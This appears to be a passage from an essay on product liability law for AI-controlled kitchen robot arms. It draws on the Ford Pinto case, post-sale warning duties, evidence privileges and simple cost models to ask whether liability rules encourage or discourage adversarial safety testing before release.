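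Ford had crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet a proposed federal standard on fuel leaks in a 20 mph impact. The car didn't meet the standard. When a moving barrier struck prototypes from behind at 21 mph, the impact drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. In a production car at the same speed, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head pierced the tank. Ford also tested safer versions. A rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at 21 mph, a reinforced rear structure passed at 20 mph, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 mph. Most individual fixes cost between $2 and $10 per car. A $15.30 package of fixes would have made the tank safe when a car the size of a Ford Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 mph.

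Ford's liability for punitive damages depended on more than a failed test. The opinion describes the industry's standard of care as redesigning and retesting a prototype that failed, which Ford didn't do before selling the Pinto. There was also evidence that the results had reached the vice presidents who approved the car. A 1971 report recommended that Ford save $20.9 million by delaying fuel tank protection on all its models, though the protection cost only $4 to $8 per car. The judges held that a jury could find "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury. They were reviewing a verdict, so they had to read the evidence in the winners' favour. Much of it came from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who said he was retired early for speaking out about safety, while Ford cited absences and poor work.

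Ford also tried to keep out the report and film of one crash test, because the filler neck had come off in the test but not in Gray's car. The judges let the jury see them because the test had also shown bolts puncturing the tank, which helped to prove that Ford knew of the danger. By that reasoning, a robot maker can't keep out a record of its arm knocking over a mug in adversarial testing just because the accident involved a kettle.

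A claimant who wants to prove the defect itself, and not only the maker's knowledge, may need to show a closer match between the recorded failures and the accident. In a case about an artificial limb, a federal appeals court noted that the jury had seen reports of earlier failures as evidence that the maker had notice (*Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic*). But the court upheld the exclusion of reports of later failures, partly because the claimants hadn't shown that those failures happened in substantially similar circumstances, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic Industry, Inc*. Similarity would be easier to show for robots with identical weights, though the scenes would still have to be comparable.

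The comparison with Ford is weaker on the likelihood of injury, because everyone knows that rear-end collisions are common, whereas a 90% attack success rate doesn't measure how often a kettle will be in the way. The *Grimshaw* judges agreed with Ford that malice requires disregard of a probability of injury, not a mere possibility. A maker therefore has a decent defence against punitive damages if it found the sweep, investigated how often it would matter and honestly concluded that scalds would be very rare, though it may still owe compensation. California has since made punitive damages harder to win by requiring clear and convincing evidence.

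### Warning people who already own the robot

A maker may learn about the sweep only after the arms are in people's kitchens. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. The claimant must show four things:

1. The seller knew, or should have known, of a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller could identify the people to warn and could assume they didn't know of the risk.
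3. A warning could reach them, and they could act on it.
4. The risk was great enough to justify the burden of warning.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied this test to a golf car. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell off the back of one at a race weekend in 2006. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's counsel asked for details but apparently didn't pass the letter on within the company. The judge predicted that New Hampshire would recognise the duty and let the claimants present their evidence at trial.

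Courts in many other states have accepted some form of the duty. Iowa's Supreme Court requires the judge to instruct the jury on the specific factors, not just on reasonableness in general (LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*). Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes *Feldman*, the New Jersey antibiotic case, as saying that constructive knowledge acquired after the sale can also create the duty. A maker in New Jersey therefore can't safely stop reading the research after its robot arms have shipped.

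Robot makers will find it hard to argue that they couldn't reach their customers. Textron had to trace a golf car through its dealer, while the kettle arm's maker can message 50,000 owners in an afternoon. Reaching guests is harder. Textron's only relevant warning was on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back wouldn't see it, and a guest making tea wouldn't see a message on the owner's phone. An update that removes the sweep would protect both owners and guests.

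### What the maker can keep from the jury

Companies have sometimes claimed a "self-critical analysis" privilege for their internal safety reviews. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a Hawaiian cruise ship, slipped on deck in 1988 and blamed oil from a leaking mooring fitting. The company produced only heavily edited excerpts from its safety committee's minutes, and a jury found that it hadn't been negligent. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial, holding that no such privilege covers voluntary, routine safety reviews done before an accident. Adversarial testing before release closely fits that description.

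The judges were more open to protecting two other kinds of document. They thought disclosure was more likely to discourage candid investigations after an accident, and that it might be unfair to make a company hand over damning assessments the government had required it to write. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes lower courts that protected the analysis and recommendations in some accident reports, though one court still let the other side see the basic facts. A legislature that makes adversarial testing compulsory should therefore say whether injured people can see the results, or makers will argue that the requirement entitles them to keep the results secret.

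A maker might ask its lawyers to commission adversarial testing in the hope of keeping the results privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a claimant's lawyer can still ask an engineer under oath what the robot did. A maker also can't normally cite its good results as proof of care while claiming privilege for the bad ones. In the EU, Article 9 of the 2024 Directive lets injured people seek disclosure of test records.

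Evidence law protects repairs more than test results. Under Rule 407 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (Counsel Stack), a claimant can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the maker disputes that. The rule is meant to keep companies from putting off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

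Suppose the arm scalds one person in March, and in June the maker sends out an update that removes the sweep. In September, an arm that was offline and missed the update scalds someone else. The rule stops the first person from using the update to prove a defect, but not the second, because the update came before the second injury. The drafters' note, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), confirms that the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm.

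*Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) reports that courts also disagree about routine changes. Denise Chlopek lost most of a toe after wearing a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later changed the label to warn against that. A federal appeals court excluded the new label from evidence and called the manufacturer's motive irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a case about hernia mesh, a trial judge in Ohio required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure before excluding it. A robot maker that retrains its network every month to improve its grip might remove the sweep by accident. That update would be inadmissible under the first approach but might be admissible under the second.

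Tests run after an accident often fall outside the rule. Goldberg Segalla (2021), a law firm that defends companies, quotes a decision under which the rule doesn't cover a company's own analysis of an event, even if the analysis leads to repairs. The Ninth Circuit left this question open in *In re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), noting that two courts had limited the rule to actual repairs and one had not. Where courts take the narrow view, a maker can send out a patch without creating evidence against itself, but running a search to find out whether the patch works can create such evidence. That is a bad incentive, since a retrained network can easily have a new fault.

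### Ramakrishnan's objection to relying on lawsuits

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Bad test results already hurt a company's business, and liability adds to the harm. The results can help a claimant prove causation, and they show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. A diligent company can cite its testing as evidence of care, but it must then produce test records that the claimant will also read.

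The *Dowling* judges were much less worried. They thought companies would keep reviewing safety to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation, and noted that carmakers had gone on testing after *Grimshaw*. But carmakers also have a federal safety regulator. Ramakrishnan observes that regulators push makers of many dangerous products to test them and disclose the risks, whereas AI developers face no comparable regime. Makers of home robots are somewhere in between. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can demand disclosure of hazards in consumer products, which should include a kitchen arm, but no federal standard requires the maker to search a learned policy for hazards.

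One answer to Ramakrishnan is that ignorance doesn't protect a maker where the law attributes knowledge to it. Deliberate ignorance may be worse for the maker than ordinary carelessness, because courts can award punitive damages for reckless indifference as well as for actual knowledge. If an employee wrote "let's not test with kettles" in an email, that would be almost as damaging as a failed test. But attributed knowledge is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a signed report, and a company that never discussed kettles would have no such email.

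Another answer is that strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance, because the maker pays for injuries whether or not it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this a partial solution at best, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging to the company, since anyone who can prove that the product caused the harm is much closer to winning. Under negligence, a company's lawyer can at least tell management that good testing offers some protection.

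This part of the argument applies less to robots than to chatbots or hacking tools. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attacker used, but someone scalded when a robot arm hits a kettle usually knows which robot it was.

### When testing pays for the kettle arm's maker

Suppose the test has a 60% chance of finding the sweep (*d* = 0.6). The maker pays $500,000 for the test and, if it finds the sweep, $300,000 for the guard:

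expected cost = $0.5m + 0.6 × $0.3m = $0.68m

Assume that the maker cares only about money and wouldn't fit the guard without a test result. Assume too that a negligence court counts any maker that tests competently and acts on the results as careful, even if the test misses the sweep, so it owes nothing. An untested maker pays only when an injured person proves carelessness. Let *q* be the share of the $3.0 million of harm for which that happens. Testing is cheaper if

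$3.0m × *q* > $0.68m, so *q* > 0.68 / 3.0 ≈ 23%

That is roughly two of the seven or eight people the arm would scald. Each injury costs $400,000, so lawyers would probably take the cases, and two successful claims seem plausible. But *q* could also be zero. If the maker has deleted the weights it shipped, nobody can rerun the test, and the general chance that testing would have prevented a given scald is only 36%. A maker that skips the test and keeps poor records could then be better off financially.

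Under strict liability, an untested maker pays the full $3.0 million. A maker that tests has a 60% chance of reducing the harm to $1.2 million:

$0.68m + 0.6 × $1.2m + 0.4 × $3.0m = $2.6m

Testing therefore saves the maker $400,000, the same amount it saves society as a whole. Testing costs $0.68 million and reduces the maker's payments by $1.08 million if every injured person is paid. If only some are paid, testing saves the maker money only when their share exceeds 63%. This threshold is higher than under negligence because careful makers still have to pay for the injuries that testing doesn't prevent.

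Ramakrishnan's worry becomes serious if test records also help claimants win. Suppose everyone injured by a tested arm gets paid because the records prove their case. Testing would then be cheaper for the maker only if at least 87% of the harm from an untested arm would have led to payment anyway ($2.6m / $3.0m).

#### Adding punitive damages

Punitive damages give a maker a strong reason to fix what it finds. Once the test has revealed the sweep, the $500,000 is already spent, and under negligence the maker compares the cost of the $300,000 guard with what it will owe without one. If it owes only compensation, leaving the guard off is cheaper whenever less than 10% of the harm leads to payment. In *Grimshaw*, the reduced punitive award was 1.4 times the compensation. If the maker also owes punitive damages at that ratio, leaving the guard off is cheaper only when less than about 4% of the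 harm leads to payment.

A maker deciding whether to test has to consider punitive damages unless it is sure juries would approve of its fix. The guard still fails to prevent four scalds in ten, and a jury might think a company that knew about the sweep should have done more. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the maker has to pay for the remaining $1.2 million of harm, plus punitive damages at the *Grimshaw* ratio. That adds $432,000 to the expected cost of testing and raises the threshold for *q* from 23% to 37%. Punitive damages can therefore make a maker less willing to look for new dangers, even though they make it more willing to fix those it knows about.

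### Making it worthwhile to look

The cheapest remedy is to require companies to keep the weights they ship, their accident logs and their test reports. A network with three billion weights takes up about six gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a year to store. Record-keeping doesn't change the 23% threshold, but it makes *q* more likely to exceed that threshold, because an expert can run the test that the maker skipped. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would give makers another reason to keep test records, since courts would have to consider how well they had tested. The duty to keep records has to cover makers that never test, or it would give makers another reason to avoid testing.

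Legislatures could also impose extra damages, as Ramakrishnan suggests, on companies that injure someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose that kind of harm, or failing to hire competent, independent evaluators. Another suggestion, for catastrophic harms, would penalise a company for not using a safety precaution that a comparable developer used. That goes further than *The T.J. Hooper*, because a single competitor's use of the precaution would be enough to justify the penalty.

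A statute could partly protect good-faith findings by barring punitive damages based on a test result if the maker promptly fixed the danger or warned people. Injured people could still use the result to win compensation. Aviation offers a loose precedent: ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, set up a task force after its 2010 assembly to recommend better protection for safety information.

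The table compares these last two ideas, assuming the same 25% chance that a jury finds the guard inadequate.

| Rule | Testing pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, with punitive damages | 37% |
| No punitive damages for findings acted on in good faith | 29% |
| Double damages for makers that never investigated | 19% |
| Both changes | 14% |

On these figures, penalising makers that don't test encourages testing more than protecting test findings from use in court does, and it takes nothing away from the injured person. But a maker could avoid the penalty by testing poorly, so a court would still have to decide whether the testing was competent.

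Ramakrishnan doubts that any adjustment of damages would be enough for the most advanced AI, and wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks before release, with independent experts or officials able to check their work. In 2024 Ramakrishnan thought detailed regulation might be premature, but changed position as more dangerous capabilities emerged. One reason for the proposal is that an AI disaster could cost more than the developer owns, and damages beyond that amount would not deter it. Scalds costing $3.0 million are hardly a disaster on that scale, though they could still cost more than a start-up with little money owns.

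Required testing has the advantage of not depending on *q*. An outside tester would also make it harder for a maker to choose an easy search or hide the result, provided the maker can't pick a lenient tester or cut off access after a bad report. But a duty that applied to every robot would sometimes cost more than it saved. The guard saves a net $30 per arm, so a test with a 60% chance of finding the sweep is worth $18 per arm. If the test costs $500,000, it is worth running only for fleets of more than about 28,000 arms. A sensible rule would exempt smaller fleets from the full search or give them a cheaper shared one, but would still require their makers to test the arm with a kettle of cold water.
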